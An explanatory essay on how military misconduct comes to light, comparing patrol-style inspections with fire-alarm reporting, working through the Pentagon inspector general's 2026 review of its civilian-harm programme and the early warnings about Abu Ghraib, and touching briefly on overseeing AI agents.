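# Police patrols and fire alarms: how misconduct by armed forces comes to light, and whether AI agents can be overseen the same way

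## Two ways of watching an armed force

Civilian oversight of the armed forces means checking how soldiers use the weapons and authority the state gives them. Governments, legislatures, courts and the armed forces' own officials all do it. Much of it concerns budgets and strategy. A smaller and harder part concerns misconduct, such as soldiers unlawfully killing civilians, abusing prisoners or assaulting one another, and officers filing false reports about it. Political scientists sort the methods into two kinds. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer looks for wrongdoing through inspections, audits or continuous review. In fire-alarm oversight, the overseer waits for someone else to notice and report it.

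Soldiers serve in nested units. In the US Army a squad has about ten people, a platoon a few dozen, a company one or two hundred, and a battalion several companies. Each unit's commander answers to the commander of the next larger unit, and this line of superiors is called the chain of command. Orders go down the chain and reports go up it, so a soldier who reports abuse by the ordinary route may be reporting it to the person responsible. Two kinds of official work partly outside the chain. An inspector general audits an agency on the office's own initiative and also receives complaints about it. A judge advocate is a uniformed lawyer who advises commanders and works in military justice. After an operation that may have harmed civilians, the military can make a civilian harm assessment, which is its own finding on whether the operation killed or injured any. Retaliation means punishing someone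 for reporting, for example with a bad evaluation, a lost promotion or a discharge.

### Delegating force to people who know more

An elected government hires professionals to fight its wars, and they know more about the job than it does. Scholars call the party that delegates a task the principal, and the party that carries it out and knows more about what happened the agent. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes two such relationships, in which the public delegates governing to the government and the government delegates the use of force to the military. Voters are therefore two steps removed from anything a platoon does, and are often thousands of miles away.

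McCubbins argues in *Abdication or Delegation?*, an essay on Congress and the federal agencies, that three conditions let an agent escape control. The agent can act without prior approval, so the principal can only respond afterwards. The agent and the principal want different things. And the principal has no effective check once the agent has acted, often because it hired the agent for expertise it lacks and so cannot judge the work. A patrol in a distant valley almost always acts without prior approval, since no minister can veto a shot before a soldier fires it, and distance and secrecy make its actions hard to check later. Whether soldiers and governments want different things is more arguable. Most soldiers do not want to kill civilians, but they want to come home alive, and their commanders want a clean record and few visits from headquarters. Any of these wishes can conflict with the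 government's orders.

The same gap in knowledge affects officers' advice. *Agency Theory*, an article on civil-military relations in Africa, compares the civilian leader to a car owner who has to ask a mechanic which repairs the car needs, even though the mechanic profits from repairs. Similarly, a general who dislikes a mission can overstate its cost. The problem extends to AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that their speed and scale make them even harder to watch.

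*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes three ways a principal can learn what an agent did. The principal can look for itself, which takes time and reduces what it gained by delegating. It can ask the agent, who may not want to share what it knows. Or it can listen to a knowledgeable third party, who saves the principal the work of looking but may have private reasons to mislead. If looking takes too much time or effort and nobody else is believable, the principal has in effect given up control of the power it delegated.

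### Why Congress prefers alarms

The terms "police patrol" and "fire alarm" come from a debate about the US Congress. Many scholars had complained that Congress gave its powers to federal agencies and then neglected to supervise them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argued that members of Congress did supervise the agencies, but mostly by a method that takes little of their time and so looks like neglect from outside.

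On a patrol, members of Congress and their staff read documents, commission scientific studies, make field visits and hold hearings to look for problems. Under an alarm system, Congress writes rules that let citizens and interest groups watch instead. It gives them access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, and makes it easier for them to organise. A legislature that waits without having given anyone the means to see or to complain is not practising fire-alarm oversight in this sense.

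The argument starts from three assumptions, which Magazinnik lists in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture slides. The technological assumption is that both kinds of oversight are available. The motivational assumption is that members of Congress want to win re-election, so they seek credit and avoid blame. The institutional assumption is that executive agencies act as agents of Congress.

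Patrols therefore look like a poor use of legislators' time. Members on patrol spend many of their hours on agency actions to which nobody objects, and they get no credit for those hours. They can examine only a sample of what the agencies do, so they miss violations outside it, and the violations they find may not matter to any voter. A complaint shows that somebody cared enough to object. The complainant has already done the work of watching, and the member who fixes the problem can claim the credit. McCubbins and Schwartz conclude that legislators will prefer alarms to patrols, and that they will not neglect oversight, because responding to alarms takes little effort and wins them votes.

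The fire-alarm account is a persuasive explanation of what suits members of Congress, but it applies imperfectly to armed forces. Members hear complaints from constituents, and the people whom soldiers harm abroad have no vote. The alarms McCubbins has in mind also depend on open procedure. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to announce a proposed policy, take comments on it and explain the decision from the evidence, which gives interested people time to learn what is coming and object. Soldiers don't announce a night raid or take comments on it beforehand, so anyone who raises an alarm about it had to be there or has to find somebody who was.

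Magazinnik also reports that the political scientist Rachel Potter finds the 1984 picture too rigidly hierarchical. She argues that agencies respond to the procedures Congress sets up, and because they move first, they can often turn those procedures to their own advantage. A military unit could do the same after a shooting, since the unit that fired usually writes the first report.

### Feaver's ranking of controls

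The political scientist Peter Feaver applied this framework to the military in *Armed Servants* (2003). The leading theory until then was Samuel Huntington's, from 1957, in which officers obey civilians because they see obedience as part of being a professional, and civilians in return leave them a free hand in military matters. Feaver kept professional honour as one influence among several, but argued that soldiers also consider whether civilians would find out about disobedience and whether they would do anything about it.

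Feaver calls obedience "working" and its opposite "shirking", though the second term is a little misleading, since a general who energetically pursues the wrong goal is also shirking. *Agency Theory* describes several ways civilians can keep the military working. The mildest are incentives. Officers value their autonomy, so civilians can offer to watch them less closely in return for good conduct. Screening, which means taking care over whom to admit and promote, is also fairly unobtrusive. Fire alarms are somewhat more intrusive. The alarm-raisers are chiefly the news media and defence think tanks, but they can also be draftees or a rival service. The navy, for example, has good reason to notice the air force's mistakes. Police patrols, meaning regular audits, mandatory reports and investigative hearings, are much more intrusive. The most intrusive step is to take back authority the military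 already holds, either by giving the job to another arm of the state or by having civilians plan operations themselves. Civilians can also narrow the job in advance, for instance by writing the rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force.

The choice depends on cost as well as principle. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarizes Feaver's theory as holding that the more monitoring costs, the less intrusive it is likely to be. This suggests that civilians watch least closely in remote places and secret operations, where watching is hardest and outsiders also see little.

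Economists who write about principals and agents tend to assume that a principal who catches a shirking agent will punish it. Feaver's main addition to the general theory is to drop this assumption, because punishing an army is awkward. Civilians can cut its budget, force officers out or retire them at a lower rank, bring criminal charges under military law, or rebuke a general in public. They can also monitor the army more closely, which officers dislike enough for it to count as a penalty. But soldiers know that civilians may lack the nerve or the political strength to do any of this.

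Feaver's theory defines shirking by what civilians want, which limits its use for studying misconduct. "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong," Feaver writes, as a reason for soldiers to carry out even foolish policies. But an abuse that civilian leaders ordered or quietly welcome is not shirking on this definition, and a system that reports only to those leaders will not stop it. The theory also treats the military as more unified than it is. *Principled Agents*, a 2017 extension of Feaver's work, finds that each of the four US services tends to interpret ambiguous policy through its own culture, so the same instruction can produce different conduct in different services.

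### When to believe an alarm-raiser

An alarm-raiser is anyone outside the overseer's own staff who reports wrongdoing, such as a soldier, lawyer, journalist, victim or monitoring group. Some are mistaken and some lie. Lupia and McCubbins built a small model to find out when an overseer can learn anything from alarm-raisers.

In the model, an agency has proposed a new policy, *o*, and the principal must either accept it or keep the status quo, *sq*. Both policies are points on a line from 0 to 1, and each player wants the outcome closest to their own favourite point. The alarm-raiser knows where *o* is, but the principal does not. The alarm-raiser tells the principal whether *o* is better or worse for the principal than *sq*, and is free to lie. With probability *v*, a verifier then reveals the truth, and an exposed liar incurs a penalty *t*. The principal can also look for itself before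 deciding, but doing so reduces its payoff.

The expected penalty for a lie is therefore *t* × *v*. A lie can gain the alarm-raiser at most the distance between *o* and *sq*, so lying is not worthwhile when that distance is smaller than *t* × *v*. Suppose the penalty is 0.4 and the chance of verification is one in four. The expected penalty is then 0.1, so the alarm-raiser has no reason to lie about a difference smaller than that. A principal who hears an alarm can infer that either it is true or the stakes were high enough to be worth the risk.

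Lupia and McCubbins derive four conditions that help a principal learn, and each has a military counterpart.

- A penalty for lying. A soldier who signs a false statement risks a court-martial, and an anonymous caller risks nothing.
- Costly action that the principal can observe. In the model this is mainly the agency's own cost of making a proposal, which shows that the proposal must change something. The same logic applies to a soldier who names members of his own platoon and has to go on living with them.
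- Similar preferences. People who want the same outcome have little reason to mislead each other.
- A chance of verification. This can come from a photograph or a second witness, or from a rival who would enjoy proving the alarm-raiser wrong.

Except in a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient. If all four are missing, the principal learns nothing from alarms.

Bawn's (1994) comment on the model, *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, argues that people who raise alarms are by definition affected by the decision, and that their views will usually be more extreme than those of either Congress or the agency. If that is right, an overseer should not count much on sharing their preferences and has to rely mostly on penalties and verification. For a military overseer, verification means that someone must be able to visit the village, pull the video and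 interview the rest of the squad.

Retaliation makes reporting risky, so a report made despite it is more credible, but fewer people report. An overseer who tolerates retaliation will receive a few very credible reports and won't learn what the other witnesses saw.

### How alarms change the behaviour they report on

Even truthful alarms can do damage if they all come from one side. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, take an example from the economist Canice Prendergast, in which students complain to the professor when a teaching assistant marks them too low but never when the assistant marks them too high. A teaching assistant who wants to avoid complaints will drift towards generous marks, and the professor, who hears only about harshness, will not notice. Cameron and Gordon find many of the same problems when political activists sound alarms about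 politicians.

Cameron and Gordon also describe a "boy who cried wolf" problem, which other scholars worked out for the US courts. A judge on an appeals panel can dissent to signal to the Supreme Court that the panel has strayed. But a judge with extreme views will dissent over minor matters, and the Supreme Court will learn to ignore that judge even when the panel really has strayed. Cameron and Gordon put much of their hope in easy verification. In an election, the challenger's accusations against the incumbent can be very informative, but only if voters can check them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent calls them fake and voters disregard them.

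A military force faces the same hazard, and its direction depends on who can complain. If villagers can complain and be heard, soldiers will hear about the shots they fire but little about the shots they hold back, and some may grow too cautious to protect people. If only fellow soldiers can complain, the bias is reversed, because they will object when restraint endangers them but may not report a farmer's death. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, using the Los Angeles police as its example, describes a similar choice between internal overseers who are biased against the public and external overseers who make officials worry too much about investigation. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* (Lohmann and Hopenhayn 1998) reaches a related result for regulators, whose decisions are biased and inconsistent when the signals are coarse and the instruments of oversight are simple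 relative to the complexity of the job.

A principal might use neither method and judge the agent by results. *Fire At Will* (Alexander and Holloway, 2026) models something close to this for US civil servants. In the model, officials who share the administration's party work harder when they are judged by whether projects succeed than when they are monitored under rules that require proof before a dismissal. Alexander and Holloway count judging by results as a form of fire-alarm oversight, which stretches the term, since no third party reports anything. Judging by results is also of little use against abuse, because a raid can succeed or a prison can deliver intelligence while the people inside suffer.

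Stephen Saideman and Philippe Lagassé propose a third form of oversight, "community policing". Saideman (2019) argues in *Civil Oversight?* that patrols suit a principal who distrusts the agent, alarms suit moderate trust, and community policing suits high trust. Under community policing, the agent volunteers a great deal of information and the principal respects the agent's autonomy in return. Saideman and Lagassé start from a case in Belgium, whose air force Russia accused in October 2016 of killing civilians in Syria. A parliamentary committee with clearance to read secrets met and received enough information to show that the accusation was baseless, and the opposition let the matter drop.

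That was an easy way to deal with a false alarm from a government with every motive to lie, and it worked because members of parliament could check. But Saideman says that community policing does not aim to detect misbehaviour, and it relies on the account of the agent, who has the most to hide when something has gone wrong. Saideman also calls it fragile. Both countries in the study, Belgium and New Zealand, adopted it after scandals or crises that other means had brought to light.

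### The alarm chain

An alarm has to survive several steps before it does any good. Somebody sees the act. That person reports it. The report reaches a person with the power to respond. Then somebody confirms it. Call this the alarm chain. Each step happens with some probability, given that the earlier ones have happened, and the chance that the whole alarm works is the product:

P(alarm works) = P(seen) × P(reported) × P(reaches power) × P(confirmed)

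Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90% of abuses have a witness, witnesses report 30% of those, half of the reports reach someone with power, and investigators confirm 40% of those. The chance of catching any one abuse by alarm is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.054, or about one in nineteen, even though none of the four figures is absurdly low.

If inspectors visit 10% of units and spot 60% of the abuses there, patrols catch 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, or 6%, of abuses. That is slightly more than the 5.4% caught by the alarm system, even though nearly every abuse in that system has a witness. If the two work independently, the chance that at least one catches a given abuse is 1 − (0.946 × 0.94), or about 11%.

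The product also shows which improvements would help most. If somebody saw every abuse, the alarm's chance would rise only from 0.054 to 0.06. If every witness reported, it would rise to 0.18. In this example, protecting witnesses would therefore help much more than adding cameras. In practice, the links affect one another. If a new hotline doubles the number of reports and half of the new ones are mistaken, investigators may confirm a smaller share of reports, which brings back the crying-wolf problem.

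The optimistic case for alarms is that they will probably expose a habit of abuse, even though any one abuse will probably stay hidden. Suppose a force commits twenty abuses, each with an independent 0.054 chance of exposure by the alarm. The chance that the alarm catches at least one is 1 − 0.946^20, or about two in three. With patrols added, on the same assumption, the chance is about 90%.

That result depends on the assumption of independence. Witnesses in the same platoon share a commander and a set of friends, and often took part in the abuse themselves. Suppose the 30% reporting rate is an average over two sorts of unit. In 70% of units nobody ever reports, because everybody fears the same sergeant, and in the other 30% every witness reports. A randomly chosen abuse still has a 0.054 chance of coming out by alarm. But if all twenty abuses happen in one unit, the alarm almost certainly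 catches at least one if witnesses there report, and catches none if they don't. The overall chance of catching at least one drops from 67% to about 29%, and it can never pass 30%, however many abuses the unit commits.

Adding witnesses to a single act runs into the same limit. If five witnesses decide independently and each has a 30% chance of reporting, there is an 83% chance that at least one reports. If a shared reason for silence means that either all five report or none do, the chance is 30%, the same as with one witness. Patrols are also limited, because inspectors miss twenty abuses as surely as one in a unit they never visit, but an overseer can raise that limit by sending more inspectors. Raising the limit on alarms takes a witness who does not share the reason for silence, usually an outsider such as a medic from another unit, a chaplain, a visiting reporter or a prisoner's family.

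The product leaves out time, so an alarm that takes three years to reach somebody with power counts the same as one that takes a week, although in three years the evidence may disappear and the abuse may spread. For any real case, it is therefore worth recording who knew first, who raised the alarm, how long the authorities and the public took to learn of the abuse, and what consequence followed.

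### Deterrence

Catching abuses is partly a means of preventing the next one. The usual condition is that a person who weighs the odds will hold back if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the act.

With the invented figures above, patrols and alarms together detect 11% of abuses, so the penalty must be about nine times the offender's gain to deter abuse. With alarms alone, it must be more than eighteen times the gain. Both calculations assume that everyone caught is punished, which Feaver rejects. Lupia and McCubbins also allow for unpunished offenders in the case of lying alarm-raisers, by multiplying the chance of being caught, the chance that punishment follows, and the size of the penalty. If only half of detected offenders are punished, the penalty must double to deter equally well.

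The average chance of detection is misleading here too, because offenders know whether their own platoon is silent or open. In a silent platoon, only inspectors can catch a soldier, so the chance of detection is 0.06 and the penalty must be about seventeen times the gain to deter him. In an open platoon, the chance is 0.23 and the penalty must be a little over four times the gain. The same prison sentence can therefore deter a soldier in an open platoon and have almost no effect on one in a silent platoon.

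Perhaps few soldiers reason like this in the minutes after a friend has died. The condition probably describes commanders better, since a commander deciding whether to bury a report has time to think about who else might tell. Burying reports is also one of the things that keep the alarm chain weak.

### The cases that came to light

Researchers can study only the military misconduct that somebody discovered, and the alarm chain shows how unusual that sample is. With the same invented figures, witnesses see 900 of every 1,000 abuses and report 270. Of those reports, 135 reach a person with power, and investigators confirm 54. Inspectors separately find 60 abuses, about three of which are among the 54. So roughly 111 of the 1,000 abuses become known.

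Of the 900 witnesses, 630 said nothing, but a historian who reads the files on the 54 could conclude that witnesses usually speak up, because in every one a witness did, the report got through and an investigator did the job. The silent platoons raised no alarms, so in the files they will look like the best-behaved units in the army. Famous cases can show how a channel works, how long it takes and who suffers for using it. They are nearly useless for estimating how often it fails, and a long list of scandals may even be a good sign, if it means that people are reporting.

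One remedy is to examine some cases that nobody complained about. Cuellar (2006) proposes that overseers systematically audit samples of executive officials' discretionary decisions, borrowing from the way courts judge large class actions by trying a sample of the claims. Suppose inspectors of the invented army choose units at random, and are known to visit a tenth of units and spot 60% of the abuses there. If they discover 60 abuses, there were about 1,000 in total. A count of alarms doesn't allow this estimate, because nobody knows what share of witnesses kept quiet. Comparing the inspectors' discoveries with the alarms also gives a rough check on the alarm system. If only three of the 60 discoveries had also been reported by alarm, the system is catching about one abuse in twenty. Both estimates assume that the inspectors could have gone anywhere. If some abuses happen where neither inspectors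 nor outside witnesses can go, such as a secret prison, the estimated total will be too low, and neither the inspections nor the alarms will reveal the error.

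## Direct supervision: inspections, audits and standing reviews

A patrol begins when an overseer decides what to inspect. The inspectors need access to people and records. They compare what they find with a rule, such as a law, a regulation or a published plan, and write a report. Somebody then has to check whether the inspected office has fixed anything. A patrol can fail at any of these steps. In the invented army, inspectors caught 6% of all abuses. If a fifth of the units they choose refuse them access, and commanders act on only half of what they report, the share of abuses corrected falls to 2.4% (0.06 × 0.8 × 0.5).

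The inspector general of the Department of Defense (DoD), which since September 2025 has also used the title Department of War, does much of this work at the Pentagon. The office runs a complaint hotline, chooses its own evaluations, and carries out some reviews on a fixed schedule. For example, the Lead Inspector General for Operation Southern Spear (2026) must report to Congress every quarter on the US campaign against suspected drug boats. Because these reviews are scheduled, nobody has to decide each time that an awkward subject deserves attention.

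Among other work, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) describes two inspections from 2021. In the first, inspectors found that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had followed its procedures for choosing targets, but that its records of reported civilian casualties might contain errors and omissions. In the second, they found that Central Command's and Special Operations Command's rules for reporting violations of the laws of war did not match the Defense Department's. The inspectors were not looking for unlawful killings in either case, but a command with bad records of civilian deaths will have trouble noticing a pattern in those deaths.

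### The 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm

The Pentagon tried to fix this kind of fault with the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022. In 2018 Congress had required a policy on civilian casualties, but the plan followed press reports of botched airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria and pressure from campaigners, according to *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, a Just Security article by a staff member of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict. If so, alarms raised by outsiders led the Pentagon to set up its own patrols.

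The plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, with a deadline of September 2025. It placed specialists in the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region or field. Some would map where civilians were before an attack, and others, known as red teams, would challenge the planners' assumptions about a target. After an attack, civilian harm assessment cells would examine reports of casualties. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, run by the Army, trained and advised these staff, and a steering committee of senior officials supervised the programme. The Stimson Center (2024) reported that the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the 166 planned posts by October 2024.

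### The evaluation of May 2026

That same month the inspector general's office began an evaluation of the plan on its own initiative. The inspectors sent questions to the steering committee, the armed services, the combatant commands and the intelligence agencies, and asked for supporting documents. They visited the Center's office in Virginia and the Joint Special Operations Command in North Carolina, and met nine outside groups, including Amnesty International USA and Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths.

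Officials working for the under secretary for policy refused to let the inspectors watch a steering committee meeting or access the software that tracked progress on the plan. The Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior officer, insisted that it had checked what the commands claimed to have done, but the inspectors could not confirm this without the software. Policy officials told them the software's data was too unreliable to be worth reading anyway.

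In February 2025 the inspectors rated seven of the objectives "mostly complete" and four "partially complete", though their appendix lists six and five. These labels can overstate progress. An action was "mostly complete" if more than half of the offices responsible had finished it or expected to finish by the deadline, and an objective was "mostly complete" if more than half of its actions were. For example, an objective with 11 actions, each assigned to ten commands, would be "mostly complete" if six commands expected to finish the same six actions on time. Only 36 of the 110 assignments would be on schedule, and none would have to be finished.

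"Complete", however, was a very strict label, because one command missing one action could keep a whole objective from being rated complete. This affects how to read the headline finding that the department had fully met none of the 11 objectives by the deadline. The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) describes all 133 actions as incomplete, which goes further than the inspectors did.

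The larger problem was that the department had begun to undo its progress. In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, eliminate the Center or shrink it drastically. The Army also wanted to abolish the plan and the policy behind it. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but his subordinates acted as if he had approved the proposals. The steering committee did not meet after December 2024, specialists left or moved to other jobs, and one command had given up most of its civilian-harm work by March 2025. In July 2025 the inspectors lowered their ratings of all 11 objectives to "at risk".

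| Objective | Rating in February 2025 (appendix) | What was missing or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steering committee | Partially complete | Meetings, after December 2024 |
| Center of Excellence | Mostly complete | Staff and leaders |
| Doctrine, training and exercises | Partially complete | Final updates from the services; many specialist officers |
| Knowledge of civilians in targeting | Mostly complete | Intelligence products that used this knowledge |
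| Mistaken targets and biased judgement | Partially complete | Common levels of certainty for identifying a target; secure funding for red-team training |
| Reporting and database | Mostly complete | A working database |
| Assessment and investigation procedures | Mostly complete | Minimum standards; practice and training for the assessment cells |
| Guidance on responding to harm | Partially complete | Up-to-date interim regulations |
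| Help to allied forces | Mostly complete | Finished assessments of allies |
| Multinational operations | Partially complete | Army and Air Force exercises that covered the subject |
| Dedicated posts | Mostly complete | Staff, whom commands reassigned; most funding in the 2026 budget proposal |

The database was supposed to hold reports of civilian harm from every command in one format, and the Center needed it for three of the nine purposes Congress had given it by law. The inspectors write that it was on track for first use on 1 October 2025, but they also report in an appendix that testers had found it unusable. The Army then stopped paying for it. It might have failed even with the money, but without the database the department had no common record in which to look for patterns.

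The inspectors recommended that the Joint Staff help commands adopt standard training and guidance, and that the policy office write a plan for complying with the law. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, answered that the department already complied because it had appointed the senior official the law requires and the Center still had full-time staff. The inspectors replied that the law also gives the official and the Center specific duties. Both recommendations were unresolved when the inspectors published their report on 13 May 2026. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell told Stars and Stripes (2026) that final decisions were pending and that the department remained committed to minimizing civilian harm.

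Staff at the Center and the commands knew about the cuts first, and some of them told reporters. The Intercept had an account from five current and former officials more than a year before the inspectors published. The inspectors saw the damage by July 2025, finished a draft that September and waited until January 2026 for the last of the department's comments. The public got their findings 15 months after the proposals to close the Center. If the cuts are reversed, publicity may be the reason. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program*, reported in August that the backlash over civilian deaths might lead to a partial restoration.

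### The charge of whitewash

Wes Bryant, the Center's chief of civilian harm assessments until 2025, lost his job after blowing the whistle on the effort to dismantle the programme, according to The Intercept. He told the publication that the evaluation was "completely whitewashed of the truth". He said the inspectors ignored a deliberate shutdown, in which the department ended 90% of the posts and left the Center as "a shell on paper".

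Bryant has an obvious grievance, but other people have confirmed much of this account. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) says that the Center went from about 40 people in January 2025 to 9 that September, a cut of more than three quarters, though the report calls it about two thirds. Central Command's commander told Congress that nine of the command's ten civilian harm staff had moved to other jobs. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) cites two defence officials who said that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

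"Whitewash" still seems too strong. The inspectors did report the proposals to close the Center, the lost staff and the defunded database, and they warned that the department might be breaking its own legally required policy. But they had set out to measure progress against a plan, and by that measure a shutdown looks like a very long delay. They listed slow hiring and poor guidance from the committee as causes alongside the decision to stop.

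### An AI assistant for civilian-harm work

While it was losing staff, the Center built a prototype AI assistant. It loaded its reference material on civilian harm into AskSage, the Army's AI platform, and worked with a company to connect the assistant to the Maven Smart System, AI-enabled software that headquarters use for targeting and planning. In an exercise by the XVIII Airborne Corps, civil affairs staff using the assistant validated information about the civilian environment in 97% less time. Three other corps asked for access.

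The department gives no figure for how often the faster checks were right, which is what a targeting officer would most need to know before relying on them. It also does not describe the assistant judging reports of civilian deaths, although Turse writes that the assistant was meant to speed up assessments. The tool helps staff learn about civilians during an operation but does not inspect anyone's conduct. That could change, because a study that the Center commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses recommended using AI to analyse data on civilian harm in a large war, where examining every incident separately may be impossible.

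### Who can dismiss the inspector

Inspectors general work inside the departments they inspect, and the president can remove them. On 24 January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed a group of them in emails that cited "changing priorities", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, was among those dismissed. He and seven others sued, arguing that the president had not given Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. That September the judge, Ana Reyes, agreed that the president had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports her reasoning that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm. On that reasoning, the notice rule gives Congress a month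 to object but does little to protect the inspector.

The inspectors who had begun the civilian-harm evaluation continued it after Storch's removal. But appointing his successor, Platte B. Moring III, took nearly a year, and Moring's earlier ties to the administration have led some people to doubt the office's independence, Just Security reports.

Inspectors general elsewhere in the government were also losing staff. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that in May 2026 the average Cabinet department's inspector general had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. In the first half of fiscal 2026 these offices issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than their average for 2020 to 2024. The Treasury, Education and Housing offices lost the most staff, 25% to 31%, and their investigative reports fell by more than half. Report counts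 don't measure quality, but the Partnership sees little sign that the offices have switched to fewer, more ambitious reports. If the invented army's inspectors lost 19% of their staff and visited 19% fewer units, patrols would catch 4.9% of abuses instead of 6%.

Fear may do more damage than the missing staff. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* quotes an anonymous senior official in one of these offices, who said colleagues were "scared to death to do anything". This is one person's account, and nobody can count the audits that officials don't open out of fear.

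Germany's military watchdog answers to parliament, the Bundestag, instead. Article 45b of the constitution, the Basic Law, provides for a parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, who protects soldiers' basic rights and helps the Bundestag supervise the military. The Bundestag elects the commissioner for five years, and the defence minister cannot dismiss the commissioner. By law, the commissioner can visit any unit or headquarters at any time without notice and can demand information and files from the ministry. The minister can refuse only for compelling reasons of secrecy, must make that decision personally or through a deputy, and has to defend it before the Bundestag's defence committee. Under a similar rule in Washington, a senior official would have had to explain to Congress why the inspectors could not watch a meeting.

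The commissioner cannot give orders, and relies on recommendations, referrals to prosecutors and an annual report to the Bundestag. The job centres on the treatment of soldiers, so a commissioner is more likely to hear about bullying in a barracks than about a farmer's death abroad. One person making unannounced visits can see only a small part of a force of more than 180,000.

### What patrols cost and what they miss

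McCubbins and Schwartz saw wasted time as the main drawback of patrols, and the 2022 plan involved some waste. Its drafters assigned many actions to every combatant command, although most had not carried out strikes recently. The steering committee did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024, and even then it sometimes wrote only "combatant commands". Earlier that year, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, had found that officials in one office did not know what the finished plan should look like. It recommended setting goals to measure the plan's effect, but the Pentagon disagreed with the recommendation. Inspectors could therefore count finished actions but had no agreed way to tell whether the plan was saving lives.

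The programme was cheap. The Pentagon had estimated that it needed $72.8 million, according to Just Security, and Congress provided $11.6 million for fiscal 2026. Even $72.8 million is only about five cents for every thousand dollars of the Pentagon's $1.5 trillion budget request for 2027. Officials at the Joint Staff and the commands told the inspectors that cutting the programme would also do military harm, since a strike on the wrong target wastes munitions and can damage alliances.

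The best argument for direct supervision is that inspectors can find a fault before it harms anyone. For instance, they found that the Joint Staff had set no common level of certainty that commanders must reach before treating a target as positively identified. No villager could have complained about that, and a soldier trained in one command might never learn that another did it differently.

Inspectors will still overlook wrongs that their chosen rule does not cover. On 11 May 2026 the inspector general's office opened an evaluation of Southern Command, which runs US operations in Latin America and the Caribbean. By 12 May the command's strikes on suspected drug boats had destroyed 58 vessels and killed at least 182 people, according to Military Times (2026). The administration calls the strikes lawful but has offered little public evidence that the boats carried drugs. Legal experts and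 Democratic lawmakers call the strikes extrajudicial killings.

In its opening memo, *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026), the DoD Office of Inspector General set out to determine whether the military followed the six phases of its targeting cycle. Staff set the commander's objectives, develop and rank targets, analyse which weapons would work, obtain the commander's decision, plan and carry out the mission, and assess the result. AP reported that the inspectors will not examine whether the strikes are legal. A headquarters could complete all six phases perfectly for a boat it had no right to attack, and the inspectors would have nothing to report. The memo does allow them to revise the question during the evaluation. It also cites their legal right of access to any people and records they judge necessary, although that right had not got them into the steering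 committee's meeting.

The Pentagon's annual count of civilian deaths also leaves out the people killed on the boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The inspector general's office declined to give an end date when the evaluation opened. On 30 November another strike killed six people (Ceder, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*, 2026).

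## How the abuse at Abu Ghraib was detected and exposed

Between October and December 2003, American soldiers guarding Abu Ghraib, a prison about 20 miles west of Baghdad, beat prisoners, kept them naked for days, forced them into sexual poses and photographed them. Most of the guards involved belonged to the 372nd Military Police Company. They worked in Tier 1A, a section where military intelligence held the prisoners it most wanted to question.

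Both patrols and alarms were operating that autumn. The Red Cross visited the tier in October, two generals reviewed American detention in Iraq, and a reporter published former prisoners' accounts. None of this stopped the abuse. The army opened a criminal investigation in January 2004, and the public first saw the photographs on 28 April.

### Warnings in 2003

An early alarm did work when soldiers at Camp Bucca, in southern Iraq, reported that four members of the 320th Military Police Battalion had beaten prisoners arriving at the camp on 12 May 2003. Criminal investigators confirmed the report and the army charged all four. The battalion later guarded Tier 1A. In *Article 15-6 Investigation of the 800th Military Police Brigade*, the report of an inquiry the army ordered in January 2004, Major General Antonio Taguba found no evidence that the battalion's commander did anything to train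 the other soldiers after the case, or that Brigadier General Janis Karpinski, who commanded the brigade above it from July 2003, did so.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) monitors the treatment of prisoners under the Geneva Conventions. Its delegates interview prisoners of their choice in private and report confidentially to the authorities in charge. They look for abuse, as a patrol does, but they are outsiders, so their reports serve as a fire alarm for commanders. The ICRC's *Report of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2004) draws on some 29 visits to 14 places in Iraq between March and November 2003.

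Some of these visits got results. In April delegates complained about interrogation methods at the Umm Qasr camp, and the systematic use of hoods and plastic handcuffs there stopped at once. In July they sent commanders about 50 allegations from the military intelligence section of Camp Cropper, at Baghdad airport, and the army closed the section shortly afterwards. Prisoners took a risk by complaining. One said that interrogators beat him harder when he threatened to complain to the Red Cross, and a former prisoner quoted in *A Scandal Breaks* said guards warned that anyone who complained would stay in jail forever.

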